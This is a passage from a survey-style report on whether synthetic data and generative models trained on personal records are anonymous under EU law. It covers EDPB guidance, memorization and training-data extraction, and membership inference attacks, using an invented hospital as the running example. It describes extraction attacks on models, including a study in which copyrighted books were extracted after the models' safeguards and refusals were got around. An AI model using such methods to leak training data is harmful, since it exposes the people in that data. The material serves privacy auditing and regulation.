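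For the invented hospital, A includes both training the generator and drawing the table. Retraining the generator without the 71-year-old man's record leaves the neighbour's guess about his diabetes as good as before, so the inference is not meaningful and, on this account, the table doesn't relate to him. If a generator retrained without the 34-year-old woman's record instead almost never produces a woman of her age and postcode with that disorder, while the original did so regularly, the inference relies on her record and the table fails No Inference.

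This leave-one-out test in the European guidance is very close to what attack researchers measure. It depends on the contribution of one person's record, which neither HIPAA's list of identifiers nor Utah's linkability wording covers. It is also clearer about the man's case than California's wording on inference.

The man keeps some protection even if the table is anonymous, because the guess "he has diabetes" is personal data once somebody makes it about him. An insurer that wrote the guess into his file would have to comply with the GDPR for that entry.

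Carrying out the comparison is harder than describing it. Training and sampling both involve random numbers, so two tables will differ even if the hospital changes nothing in the data. A row with the woman's disorder might be missing from one table by luck. The hospital would need to train many generators with her record and many without it, and compare how often the row appears. If it turned up in 40 tables out of 100 with her record and in one out of 100 without it, few people would call that the same. But the EDPB doesn't say how large a difference matters, beyond a remark in another footnote that the released data should leave the attacker with a "significantly different" belief. (Differential privacy puts a number, ε, on a closely related difference.)

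Another difficulty is that the hospital would have to repeat the exercise for each of the 10,000 patients in the training set. That may be feasible for a small statistical program, but not for a large language model. Researchers usually compare members with non-members in bulk instead, as Golob and colleagues did, but the footnote doesn't describe an average over many people.

The test can also miss people whose records reveal the same information. Suppose two sisters with the same inherited disorder live at one address and both are in the training set. If one sister's record is removed, the generator may still produce a row revealing the disorder because the other's record remains, so each sister appears to pass. The regulators could answer that D′ must omit all data relating to the person, and that one sister's diagnosis relates to the other because the disorder is inherited. That seems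 a sensible reading, though they don't discuss such a case.

A controller that has deleted the original data can't run the comparison. The EDPB allows the controller to show instead that an attacker could have drawn the same inference from general knowledge or information about the population. This creates a rebuttable presumption that the inference didn't rely on the released data.

Aggregated data isn't necessarily anonymous either. In another of the EDPB's examples, a line manager sees only the totals from a staff survey. Everyone on the team took part, and nobody gave the company culture more than three points out of five, so the manager knows that each member is critical of it. A synthetic table could reveal something similar if everyone in a small group in the training data had the same diagnosis and the generator reproduced that fact exactly.

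### How accurate an attack has to be

For the EDPB, an attack succeeds, even without certainty, if its result is close enough, and the attacker confident enough, to distinguish people and treat them differently. An attack that works on only one person in a large dataset also counts.

In one EDPB example, an attacker uses a dataset on the staff of a big organisation to infer everybody's salary with reasonable precision. The inference succeeds with significant confidence for only one employee, and the attacker can only guess which one. The EDPB concludes that the dataset does not violate No Inference despite this one success, seemingly because the attacker cannot recognise it. Nobody has a reason to treat any particular employee differently when one correct salary is hidden among thousands of doubtful ones.

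If a neighbour of the woman with the metabolic disorder finds one row with her age, postcode and rare disease, the neighbour can't tell whether the generator copied it from a patient or combined the values by chance. The table might therefore count as anonymous, at least if the neighbour knows nothing else. But the drug company could keep drawing rows from the generator until it was fairly sure that the combination came from a real patient. The table could then be anonymous while the generator that produced it is not. A hospital that tests its own data must also interpret its results carefully, because it can check every guess against the real records and an outside attacker can't.

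The strictest rule in the guidelines is that the likelihood of identification must be insignificant for every individual in a dataset. The protection need not be equal, but if it fails for some people, the entire dataset counts as containing personal data unless the controller handles the parts separately. One copied patient record among 10,000 rows is therefore enough to bring the whole table under the GDPR.

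The hospital can easily delete a patient's row from a table before publishing it, but it can't remove her from a model's weights in the same way. The straightforward solution is to retrain the model without her record, which means releasing the version that the leave-one-out test uses only for comparison. Researchers who want to study rare disorders would then lose the records they most need.

### The Data Omnibus

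All of this rests on the existing definition of personal data, which the European Commission tried to change. In November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Its data part, often called the Data Omnibus, would have specified in Article 4(1) of the GDPR that information isn't necessarily personal data just because someone could use it to identify a person. The Commission presented this as taking account of *EDPS v SRB*, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP (2026).

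The proposal went further than the ruling in one respect that matters for synthetic data. A recital, which the Council of the EU (2026) reproduced and struck out in a compromise text that February, would have made such information personal only for the third parties able to identify someone. A data broker might, for example, obtain the hospital's generator, be unable to identify any patients, and sell it to an insurer that can. The EDPB reads the case law as making the generator personal data for the broker too if such a sale is reasonably likely. Under the Commission's wording, the broker would generally have been outside the GDPR. The Commission also treated a legal ban on re-identification as a reason to disregard the risk of it, giving as an example the ban that the European Health Data Space regulation places on users of health data (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)*,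 2026).

The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, objected to the change in a joint opinion. The Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". National governments had opposed it since February, and on 21 October 2026 they agreed a negotiating position that keeps the existing definition, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. They want new provisions on pseudonymisation instead. A June draft from the Council of the EU included a clause on what happens when a holder passes coded data to a third party that could identify the people in it.

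Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, is sceptical, writing that the definition appears unchanged while the new rules are meant to make AI training easier. Under the Council's plan, the EDPB would also provide technical and legal advice to help organisations apply pseudonymisation and anonymisation consistently. That would give its work on the three criteria a firmer place in the law, whatever the final text of the guidelines.

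The European Parliament has yet to adopt a position. Marina Kaljurand, one of the members leading its work on the package, has said that the reform should not amend the definition of personal data (Tar, 2026, *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*). Members presented a first draft in July and left negotiations over amendments until after the summer. Rudl reports that Parliament is expected to settle its position in February, and talks with the Council can't begin before then. The narrower definition seems unlikely to return, since the Council and one of Parliament's lead negotiators both oppose the Commission's wording.

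## Memorization and the extraction of training data

Both of the EDPB's conditions for an anonymous model depend on how likely it is that someone could extract a person's data from it. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered names, phone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2, an early language model, just by querying it, as *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) recounts. Most later work has used books, because anyone can compare a model's output with a published novel without exposing someone's private life. The results apply most directly to the invented hospital if it builds its generator by fine-tuning a language model on patients' records, as some developers do.

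Extraction means recovering a training example from a model, word for word or nearly so. Memorization is broader and means that the model depends on one particular example. A model that reproduces a long and distinctive passage must have memorized it. Failure to reproduce a passage is only weak evidence that the model hasn't memorized it, because a different prompt or another thousand attempts might have worked.

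### How to measure extraction

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the standard test, testers give the model the first 50 tokens (the prefix) of a 100-token passage from its training data and check whether it continues with exactly the remaining 50 (the suffix). They usually have the model output its most probable token at every step (greedy decoding), so the result is a yes or no. The hospital could run this test on a discharge letter about the woman with the metabolic disorder because it has the letter, but her neighbour doesn't and so can't supply the prefix. A successful test would prove that the model had memorized the letter, but not that the neighbour could get the model to output it.

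Exact matching would miss a slightly wrong copy of the letter, even though that copy would disclose the diagnosis just as well. Near-verbatim extraction accepts any output within a set distance of the original, such as a few changed tokens. The right distance depends on the information, because a phone number with one wrong digit is useless. There are also so many near matches that adding up their probabilities can take a lot of computation, as Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) addresses this problem with a search that follows several likely continuations at once.

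Greedy decoding also differs from ordinary use. Deployed models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so one prompt can lead to many outputs. Hayes and colleagues therefore measure probabilistic extraction, the chance that the suffix appears at least once in n samples. Its chance of appearing in a single sample is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Even if each of 50 tokens has a 90% chance, the whole suffix has a chance of only about 0.5%.

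Suppose a passage has a 0.1% chance of appearing in each sample a model generates. The probability that 1,000 independent samples all miss it is 0.999^1000, or about 0.37, so it has about a 63% chance of appearing at least once. For n samples, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance per sample. For this passage, it is below 10% after 100 samples and reaches 99% after about 4,600.

The same calculation applies to rows of a table. Each patient is one of 10,000 in the hospital's training set, so a generator that copied real records at their true frequency would produce the woman's record once in 10,000 rows on average. The published table of 10,000 rows would then have a 63% chance of containing her record, and the drug company could draw 100,000 rows and be almost certain to get it. No sensible generator copies every record like this, but the calculation shows how quickly a small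 chance grows with repeated sampling.

An attacker who samples a model a thousand times and gets one correct output still has to recognise it among the 999 wrong ones. Hayes and colleagues point out that an attacker can check a phone or credit card number by other means. Nobody outside the hospital can easily check a diagnosis, so an attacker looking for one is in much the same position as the attacker in the EDPB's salary example, who has one right answer but doesn't know which it is.

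Hayes and colleagues tested their measure on Pythia, a family of open models, using 10,000 emails from the Enron corpus, which was in the models' training data. A version with 2.8 billion parameters (adjustable weights) completed 1.3% of the emails with greedy decoding, which always picks the model's top choice for the next token. With unlimited random samples, the rate rose to 9.04%. For one passage tested on a larger version, the first 36 tokens of the suffix were the model's top choices, but the 37th was its second choice, so greedy decoding got that token wrong. Random sampling reproduced the whole passage about one time in six.

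The yes-or-no test can also overstate how often users see memorized text. For the smaller model, an attacker who wanted at least even odds of extracting each email needed more than 17 samples to match the greedy rate. To check that repeated sampling wasn't producing matches by chance, the team ran the same test on emails from outside the training data. After 500,000 samples, 0.3% of those emails had reached a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 4.4% of the Enron emails.

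### With the example and without it

Extraction can't tell memory from a good guess when the text is predictable. A model that completes "the patient has type 2" with "diabetes" may owe nothing to any one letter. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) deals with this by comparing models whose training data included an example with models whose training data did not:

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x)], averaged over training sets S that contain x, minus E[M(A(S′), x)], averaged over training sets S′ that do not.

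Here x is the example, A is the training algorithm, and M measures how well the trained model does on x, for instance how often it gets the missing word right. A score near zero means that the model would do about as well on x after training on the other data alone. The score would be close to zero for the man with diabetes. For the woman, it would be 0.39, the difference between the earlier figures of 40 tables in 100 with her record and one in 100 without it.

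This is nearly the comparison in the EDPB's John Smith footnote, averaged over many training runs, but it doesn't require retraining for each person. The hospital could train 100 generators, each on a random half of its patients, so that every patient would be in the training data of about 50. These 100 runs would give a score for all 10,000 patients with much less computation than checking them one at a time, though still too much for the largest language models. A generator trained on half the data will probably memorize somewhat more than the one the hospital releases.

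Counterfactual memorization and extraction can give different results. A model can score high on counterfactual memorization for a letter that nobody will ever extract, because the letter affects the model too weakly for it to produce the whole text. For the European test, a regulator can compare the model with and without a person's record to see whether an inference relies on that person's data, and use extraction to judge whether someone could plausibly carry out the inference.

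### Books in open-weight models

Copyright lawsuits prompted the most detailed measurements so far. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models whose weights anyone can download on 200 books. They slid a 100-token window along each book in steps of ten characters. For each window, they computed the probability that the model would reproduce the second half when given the first, and counted 0.1% or more as extraction.

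Most models had memorized little or nothing of most books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B met the standard on about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, the pirated collection that supplied the test books. But it had memorized nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and about 96% of the first Harry Potter novel. The researchers got it to write out a nearly exact copy of the Harry Potter book from a few opening words. No model had memorized as much as 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, whose author is among those suing Meta.

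Because of that spread, a model can have an average extraction rate well under 1% and still completely expose a few items. The EDPB requires the likelihood of extraction to be insignificant for every individual, so a company that quotes only a low average to a regulator has not shown that it meets this standard.

Cooper and colleagues also tested their method for false positives by running it on books published in 2025, after Llama's training had ended. In one of these novels, excluding the copyright notice and popular quotations, the passage the model was most likely to reproduce had a probability of roughly one in ten quadrillion. Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, completed only famous quotations, such as Bible verses, that had probably been in its training data from other sources. For long passages, the probabilities of memorized and unmemorized text differ so much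 that the exact threshold hardly matters. It would matter for a single diagnosis or postcode, because a model can easily guess one word correctly.

### What makes a model memorize

Repetition has the best-documented effect on memorization. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole et al., 2025) trained matching models on web text and planted extra documents in the training data of some of them. It randomly assigned each document to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, so differences in recall must come from the number of copies. More copies led to more memorization. With the same number of planted copies, the models memorized passages from popular and obscure old books about equally well, with only a slight advantage for popular ones in the larger model. Harry Potter therefore seems easy to extract mainly because so much of its text recurs, and fame seems to matter only because it produces copies.

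Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) found in *The mosaic memory of large language models* that a near-duplicate can contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorization as an exact copy, and that the usual tools for removing duplicates leave near-duplicates in place. Removing only exact copies therefore solves only part of the problem. For example, if the hospital trained on letters instead of one row per person, a chronically ill woman who came to the clinic every month would have twelve letters a year repeating the same diagnosis and prescriptions in slightly different words.

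Memorization also depends on the size of the training set and on when a document appears in training. Wei and colleagues found that the same number of copies of a document had less effect in a training set of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion. Memorization of documents planted only in the first quarter of training had faded by the end, while documents planted only in the last quarter were easier to extract than those spread evenly throughout. These results suggest that fine-tuning a model on private records is risky, because it puts a small, sensitive dataset at the very end of training.

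Larger models generally memorize more. The greedy rate on the Enron emails was 0.76% for the Pythia model with one billion parameters and 3.07% for the one with 12 billion. Cooper and colleagues saw the same trend across books, though not for every book. They also found that newer Llama models usually memorized more than older ones of similar size, so developers' training choices evidently matter too.

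A model reproduces more memorized text when prompted with a longer prefix, although its weights are unchanged. With 50 tokens of context, Llama 3.1 70B could complete about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, and with 800 tokens nearly 80%. Likewise, an attacker who already knows more about someone can extract more from the model, so a patient's old friend is a greater privacy risk than a stranger with the same access.

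Repeating a record makes a model retain it more strongly. A rare record has few copies, but the model has more to retain from it because less of its content can be learned from other records. Zhao and colleagues describe the result as a redistribution of risk, in which synthetic data protects typical people well and leaves unusual ones exposed.

### Commercial models and output filters

Companies that sell access to a model over the internet train it to decline certain requests and run filters that check its output before the user sees it. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested whether they could still extract long passages from books despite these safeguards. In August and September 2025, they tried 13 books on four commercial models and counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words.

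The best extraction runs on the first Harry Potter novel recovered 95.8% of the book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Extraction required getting around safeguards in the Claude and GPT models but not in the other two. The settings differed between models, so the figures do not rank them. Most runs on other books under copyright recovered 10% or less, and runs on a novel published in July 2025, too late to be in any of the models' training data, recovered nothing.

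GPT-4.1's low figure is weak evidence that it memorized little of the book. The model refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, but a more persistent version of the procedure, which also used more of the book's text, recovered more from the same model. The weights must already have held that additional text. Cooper and colleagues quote a remark by one of them and the law professor James Grimmelmann that there is "nowhere else" extracted text could be.

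A filter hides some of a model's outputs from the user, but it doesn't change the weights set in training or the probability they give to every possible passage. The same is true of the hospital's filter, which blocks generated rows that match a real patient. With the weights of a generator based on a language model, the drug company can compute the probability of any record it has in mind in a single pass, without sampling.

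Filters can also miss near matches. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* describes a 2022 experiment by Ippolito and colleagues in which a filter blocked every verbatim copy, but memorized information still got out in a slightly altered style. The hospital's filter would likewise pass a row that gives the woman's weight as 62 kilos instead of 61. And because the filter has to compare rows with real patients, the hospital couldn't send it with the model's weights without also sending the patients' records, or at least a coded list of them.

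Filters still greatly reduce leakage to casual users, but clean output is not evidence about the model itself. Zhao and colleagues make this point about audits that search synthetic data for planted secrets. When such an audit finds none, the reason is often filtering rather than a lack of dependence on the training data.

### From books to people

Extracting a best-selling novel from a model doesn't show that a patient's letter could be extracted too, because a famous text may recur in the training data thousands of times, as pirated copies, quotations and reviews, while a private person may appear once. Contact details on web pages are a closer comparison to the patient's letter.

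Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, checked 483 email addresses, IP addresses and phone numbers by hand in the Pile, the text collection used to train the Pythia models. They gave each model up to 80 tokens of the text before each item and used greedy decoding. The 6.9-billion-parameter model repeated 13.6% of the items exactly, and the smallest repeated 2.7%. The largest model repeated nearly 20% of email addresses but, based on the published percentages, only six of about 140 phone numbers. The study doesn't report how often each item occurred in the Pile, so its results don't show how often models repeat a detail that appears only once.

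It also doesn't separate memory from guesswork, and email addresses are often easy to guess from a person's name and institution. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) make this the central objection in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* They tested three multilingual models on names, email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages, and measured how much of each answer the prompt already contained. The largest model completed 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers. Almost all the successes came from prompts that contained most of the answer, such as a fax number that differed from the phone number by a digit or two. Without those prompts, recovery fell to nearly zero in every language.

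When the models were given only a person's name and asked for the email address, about 80% of their correct answers were Gmail addresses, mostly in common formats such as firstname.surname. As with the neighbour's guess about diabetes, the models could also complete addresses from outside their training data when the hints were strong enough.

Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated the risk, which seems right for email addresses. But when a prompt contains many hints, a memorized address looks the same as a guessed one. Excluding such prompts removes the doubtful cases without showing that memorization played no part in them. The tests also covered only pretraining data, with no fine-tuned models and no access to the weights.

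The planted documents in *Hubble* give firmer evidence about memory, because Wei and colleagues knew exactly how many copies there were. They included biographies of invented people, with details such as birthplace, university, birth date and email address. When a biography appeared 16 times in the training data, an attacker who already had most of it could recover the missing fact with close to 100% accuracy from the eight-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller dataset. An attacker with only the name did much worse. Rewording the biography each time didn't prevent recovery, and after many copies it made the name-only attack more accurate. A model may therefore leak facts about a person described on several websites, even if no sentence is repeated.

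A single copy can also affect a model. On three of the benchmark tests that Wei and colleagues planted in the training data, the model answered questions more accurately after seeing them once. The questions were quiz-style, though, and answering them slightly more accurately is very different from reproducing someone's address.

The hospital would most likely build a language-model generator by fine-tuning. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models revealed more personal details even before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning consistently increased the number in models with fewer than four billion parameters, but not in those with 8 to 12 billion. Details revealed before fine-tuning can't come from the fine-tuning data, so some of what such tests count as leakage must be guesswork or left over from earlier training. A hospital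 would have to test its model before and after fine-tuning to learn what the fine-tuning itself leaked.

In an influential early study from 2023, Carlini and colleagues got the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce near-copies of training images, drawn from those with the most duplicates in the data. Later work has examined medical scans. *Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* (2026) cites a study titled *Unconditional latent diffusion models memorize patient imaging data*. "Unconditional" means that the model generates scans without a prompt, so an attacker would need no prior knowledge of a patient to make it produce a copy, but would still have to work out whose scan it was. Zhao and colleagues add that an attacker can infer which images were in a diffusion model's training data even if it produces no copies, because it reconstructs those images with smaller errors.

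The best evidence on details that occur once comes from hospital records. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) called the definition of memorization in this setting "still an open problem", because so much of a patient's future follows from the past. In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training a model on the histories of 228,508 patients, with a random label, A or B, attached to the end of each one. Since nothing in a patient's history could predict the label, the model could do better than chance only by memorizing it.

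The model recalled the labels only slightly better than chance. It scored 0.549 for patients in the training data and 0.500 for others, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A second test gave a matching model without the labels just enough of a patient's history to be unique in the training data, then counted how often the model produced a diagnosis of depression. It did so in 16.4% of attempts for patients with depression who were in the training data and 16.8% for those who were not, so this test showed no sign that the model depended on these patients' own records.

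Those are encouraging figures, particularly since each history went through training hundreds of times, judging by the published batch size and number of steps. But the prompts were deliberately short, and the model's output may have ended before the point in the record where the diagnosis appears. Zhao and colleagues cite work in which planted secrets that look like real text leaked far more than random strings, so a random label may understate the exposure of a realistic rare diagnosis. The scores are also averages over thousands of people for a common diagnosis, depression, which about 12% of patients have, and the experiment did not measure recall of an illness that only one patient has.

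Stibbe and colleagues then trained a model on only 1,000 patients and deliberately let it overfit. It recalled the labels almost perfectly, scoring 1.000. The invented hospital's training set of 10,000 patients is between those of the two experiments in size, and much closer to the smaller one.

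## Membership inference

In membership inference, the attacker already has a person's record and tries to determine whether it was in the training set. Extraction, by contrast, succeeds when the model writes out the record itself. An attacker can infer membership reliably only if the model or its output depends on individual records, so researchers use membership inference more than any other attack to measure that dependence.

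### The game

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien et al., 2021) defines the attack as a game. A trainer draws a training set at random from a population, trains a model on it and flips a coin. The trainer then picks a record from the training set if the coin lands heads, or draws a new one from the population if it lands tails. The attacker receives the record, may query the model and draw other records from the population, and guesses whether the record came from the training set.

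This game works for the invented hospital because it chose 10,000 of its 20,000 patients at random for training. Someone who ignores the generator will guess right half the time, so any reliable improvement must come from the generator.

Training lowers a model's loss (a measure of how badly it predicts a record) on the records it trains on, so the simplest attack labels a record a "member" whenever its loss is low. But the 71-year-old man with diabetes resembles hundreds of other patients, so his loss will be low whether or not the generator trained on his record, while the 34-year-old woman with the metabolic disorder may have a high loss even if it trained on hers. A single cut-off would therefore tend to label him a member and her a non-member, regardless of whether their records were in the training data.

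Stronger attacks estimate what loss to expect for each record. The attacker trains many models of the same kind, called shadow models or reference models, on data from the same population, and includes the target's record in half of them. In the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) by Carlini and colleagues, the attacker fits one bell curve to the losses of the models trained with the record and another to the losses of those trained without it, then compares how likely the released model's loss is under each curve.

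Suppose the losses on the woman's record average 5 for shadow models that had it and 9 for those that didn't, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. If the hospital's generator has a loss of 5.5 on her record, that loss is about 400 times as likely under the first group's curve as under the second's. For the man, the two averages might be 2.0 and 2.1, and the attacker would learn little from almost any loss.

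An attacker who has only the published table can't compute the generator's loss, so the strongest attacks on synthetic tables compare the published table with tables from shadow generators. According to *ReMIA* (Scassola, Coser and Saccani, 2026), this takes hundreds of training runs and often more outside records than the training set contains. Less demanding attacks don't use shadow generators and check, for instance, how close the nearest synthetic rows are to the target's record.

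### Error rates and base rates

The attacker scores each record and labels every record above some threshold a member. The true-positive rate is the share of members above the threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members above it.

Many papers have reported average accuracy, the share of correct guesses when half the records are members. Carlini and colleagues use two imaginary attacks to explain the problem with this measure. One identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, while the other has a 50.05% chance of being right about anybody. Both are 50.05% accurate, but only the first seriously exposes anyone. When the researchers tried the simple loss attack on an image classifier, it was 60% accurate, but among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, the guess "member" was right only 48% of the time. The attack was good at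 recognising non-members, which is much less useful to an attacker.

Another common summary is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. The AUC averages over every threshold, including those at which the attacker would wrongly accuse half the non-members. Suppose the hospital's generator completely exposes ten of its 10,000 members and reveals nothing about the others. In a test against 10,000 non-members, the AUC would be 0.5005. Chance alone typically moves it by about 0.004, so nobody would notice the leak. But those ten patients would have the ten highest scores, which would happen by luck only about once in a thousand tests.

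Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. By that measure, LiRA found about ten times as many members as earlier attacks.

The reliability of a positive result depends on the share of candidates who are members, even when the attack's false-positive rate is low. Suppose an attack on the hospital's generator has a true-positive rate of 5% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Among the hospital's 20,000 patients, half of them members, it flags 500 members and 10 non-members, so a positive result is right about 98% of the time. Among a million residents of the region, only 1% of them members, it flags the same 500 members but also 990 non-members, so a positive result is right only about 34% of the time.

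In general, if π is the share of members among the candidates:

chance that a positive result is right = (TPR × π) / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π)),

where TPR and FPR are the two error rates. A positive result multiplies the attacker's prior odds by TPR/FPR, here 50. A neighbour who knows that the woman was a patient at the hospital starts at even odds, because the hospital chose half its patients, and ends at 50 to 1. A stranger working through a list of residents starts at 1 to 99 and ends at about 1 to 2. The same attack could therefore give the neighbour, but not the stranger, the degree of confidence that European guidance requires.

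### Tests that measured the date

Outsiders who study a commercial language model usually can't run a fair membership inference test, because they don't have a random sample of text that the developer left out of training. From 2023, researchers instead compared text that had probably been in the training data (members) with text from the same kinds of source that appeared after training ended (non-members). Attacks tested this way looked strong, with an AUC as high as 0.88 for passages from books.

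Old and new text differ in ways unrelated to training. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) built attacks that never query a model and that beat the best published results on all eight test sets examined. On WikiMIA, a set of Wikipedia passages, the best attack with access to a model found 43.2% of members at a 5% false-positive rate. Checking whether the latest date in a passage fell before 2023 found 52.3%, and a classifier that used only word counts found 94.7%.

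Choosing closer dates didn't entirely solve the problem. In one test comparing scientific papers from February and March 2023, the March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4", the name of a model released that month, or a formatting command for one conference's final submissions.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*, found the same flaw with a word-counting classifier and identified at least ten new attacks that researchers had tested on such data. They then tested attacks on a collection that its creators had split at random before training. Neither the older attacks nor five of the newer ones did significantly better than guessing.

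Even with random splitting, a non-member passage may consist largely of phrases the model has seen elsewhere, because text on the web is repetitive. Removing such passages can bring back the original flaw, since the remaining non-members are unusual. After one strict round of removals, the word-counting classifier could again separate members from non-members, with an AUC of 0.86 for computer code.

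Someone who looked only at dates or vocabulary could have matched the published scores, though the scores don't prove that the attacks fail. The hospital could make the same mistake by comparing its members with patients admitted a year later. An attack might then tell the two groups apart by a newly introduced drug, and the hospital would think that its generator had leaked.

### Stronger attacks on language models

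Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested five attacks on models with up to 12 billion parameters, using randomly split data. The AUC stayed below 0.6 for every kind of text except computer code. They attribute the low scores to the enormous amount of training text, which is used roughly once in training, and to the overlap between members and non-members. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in non-member Wikipedia passages also occurred in the training data.

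Membership inference attacks confidently labelled passages from the training data as non-members after a few words were changed. This is the wrong distinction for privacy. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a paraphrase may keep the sensitive information while no longer matching the training text.

Those attacks used no shadow models, or at most a single ready-made reference model, so they might have failed because their methods were weak. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested that explanation by training more than 4,000 reference models, the largest with about a billion parameters, and running LiRA with 128 of them at a time. LiRA clearly beat guessing, but under ordinary training conditions its AUC never reached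 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.553. When one model was trained for ten passes over its data instead of one, the AUC rose from 0.573 to 0.797. This matters to the hospital because developers often make several passes over a small private dataset when fine-tuning.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, came closer to the ideal of comparing a model trained with a document to the same model trained without it. They paired 7,814 documents with others of similar length, source and difficulty, and a coin flip decided which of each pair to insert into the training data. They then reran the final 50 billion tokens of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, with the chosen documents inserted. They compared the result with the developer's own model, which had seen the same data except for the insertions.

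A single exposure had a clear effect on average. Documents inserted once gained more probability than their partners in 85.4% of pairs. But the effect varied so much between documents that it was weak evidence of whether any one of them was a member. The AUC was 0.767, and the attack found only 3.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. If 0.2% of the candidates were members, more than 99% of the documents it flagged would be non-members.

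With a separate threshold for each source, the attack found 52% of short posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange but only 5.5% of scientific papers. The true-positive rate for papers rose with repetition, from 6% after one exposure to 41% after four and 79% after eight, though these figures come from only about a hundred pairs at each level of repetition. A patient whose monthly letters repeat the same diagnosis may therefore be much easier to detect than one who visited once.

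It is far easier to show that a developer trained on a whole collection than on a single record. Banaei and colleagues estimate that 13 matched pairs would detect this 80% of the time. A regulator who suspected that a company had trained on a registry might get a confident answer from a few dozen records, even if the test were unreliable for any one patient.

The test works only with a fair comparison group. Scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues never inserted also became more probable, by almost twice as much as insertion itself added. The model had been trained on many similar papers and had learned about papers in general, just as the hospital's generator learns about diabetes from other men's records. When they compared 13 of these unseen papers with StackExchange posts, the test wrongly classified the papers as members more than 99.9% of the time.

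### Synthetic text

All these attacks need access to a model. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) asked what an attacker could learn from synthetic text alone. They prepared 1,000 artificial passages, called canaries, and flipped a coin to decide whether to add each one to a training set of film reviews or news articles. They repeated every included canary 12 times, then fine-tuned a language model on the training set and had it write a synthetic dataset of the same size.

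The attacker counted how often pairs of words occurred in the synthetic text and checked whether a canary looked more probable under those counts than under counts from reference models' text. This gave an AUC of up to 0.71 for reviews and 0.66 for news. The attack relied on slight shifts in the frequency of word pairs. A search for copied phrases would have found little, because most four-word sequences from a canary never appeared in the synthetic text.

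The same canaries were much easier to detect with access to the model's output probabilities, with an AUC between 0.91 and 0.999. A canary had to be repeated 8 to 16 times as often to be as easy to detect from the text alone. In later tests with 16 repetitions, the text-only attack found about 4% to 10% of the canaries at a 1% false-positive rate. The attack also had a large advantage, because its reference models were trained on the same private data as the target.

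Strange canaries, such as random words, were the easiest to detect in the model but left almost no trace in the synthetic text, because a model asked for ordinary film reviews rarely produces anything like them. The canaries easiest to detect in the text usually began ordinarily and ended oddly. An auditor who planted only random strings could therefore find no leak in a synthetic dataset that does leak more realistic records. For the woman with the rare disorder, this result suggests that synthetic letters might reveal less than the model that wrote them, though work on synthetic tables has found unusual records more exposed than typical ones.

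### What success and failure prove

A failed attack shows only that one method, with one kind of access, didn't work on the records it targeted. In the OLMo experiment, attacks that used only the final model had AUCs of 0.57 or less on documents that had measurably changed it. A hospital that ran only those attacks would have reported almost no leakage. Meeus and colleagues therefore treat an audit as a lower bound on the risk, because a better attack can raise the estimate.

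A membership inference attack can succeed without exposing anything in a record. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 examples that LiRA rated most likely to be members, 713 of which were. They then tried to extract those members and found that even the easiest would take about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Membership inference depends on the relative change in a passage's probability, while extraction depends on its absolute probability. If training raises a passage's probability from one in a trillion to one in a billion, an attacker with good reference models may be sure that the passage was in the data, but the model will almost never generate it.

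### When membership is the secret

When an attacker learns that a person's record was in the training set, the harm depends on what the people in that set have in common. If everyone in a registry has HIV, for example, membership reveals the diagnosis. Carlini and colleagues note that researchers first studied membership inference on medical datasets, where reliably identifying even a few people violates their privacy, no matter how many others the attacker misses.

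The hospital's training set is a random half of all its patients, so membership reveals little more than that someone has been treated there. But if the hospital trained a second generator only on patients with diabetes, learning that the man was in its training set would confirm that he has diabetes. That leak would depend on his own record, although the record would be hard to detect among hundreds like it.

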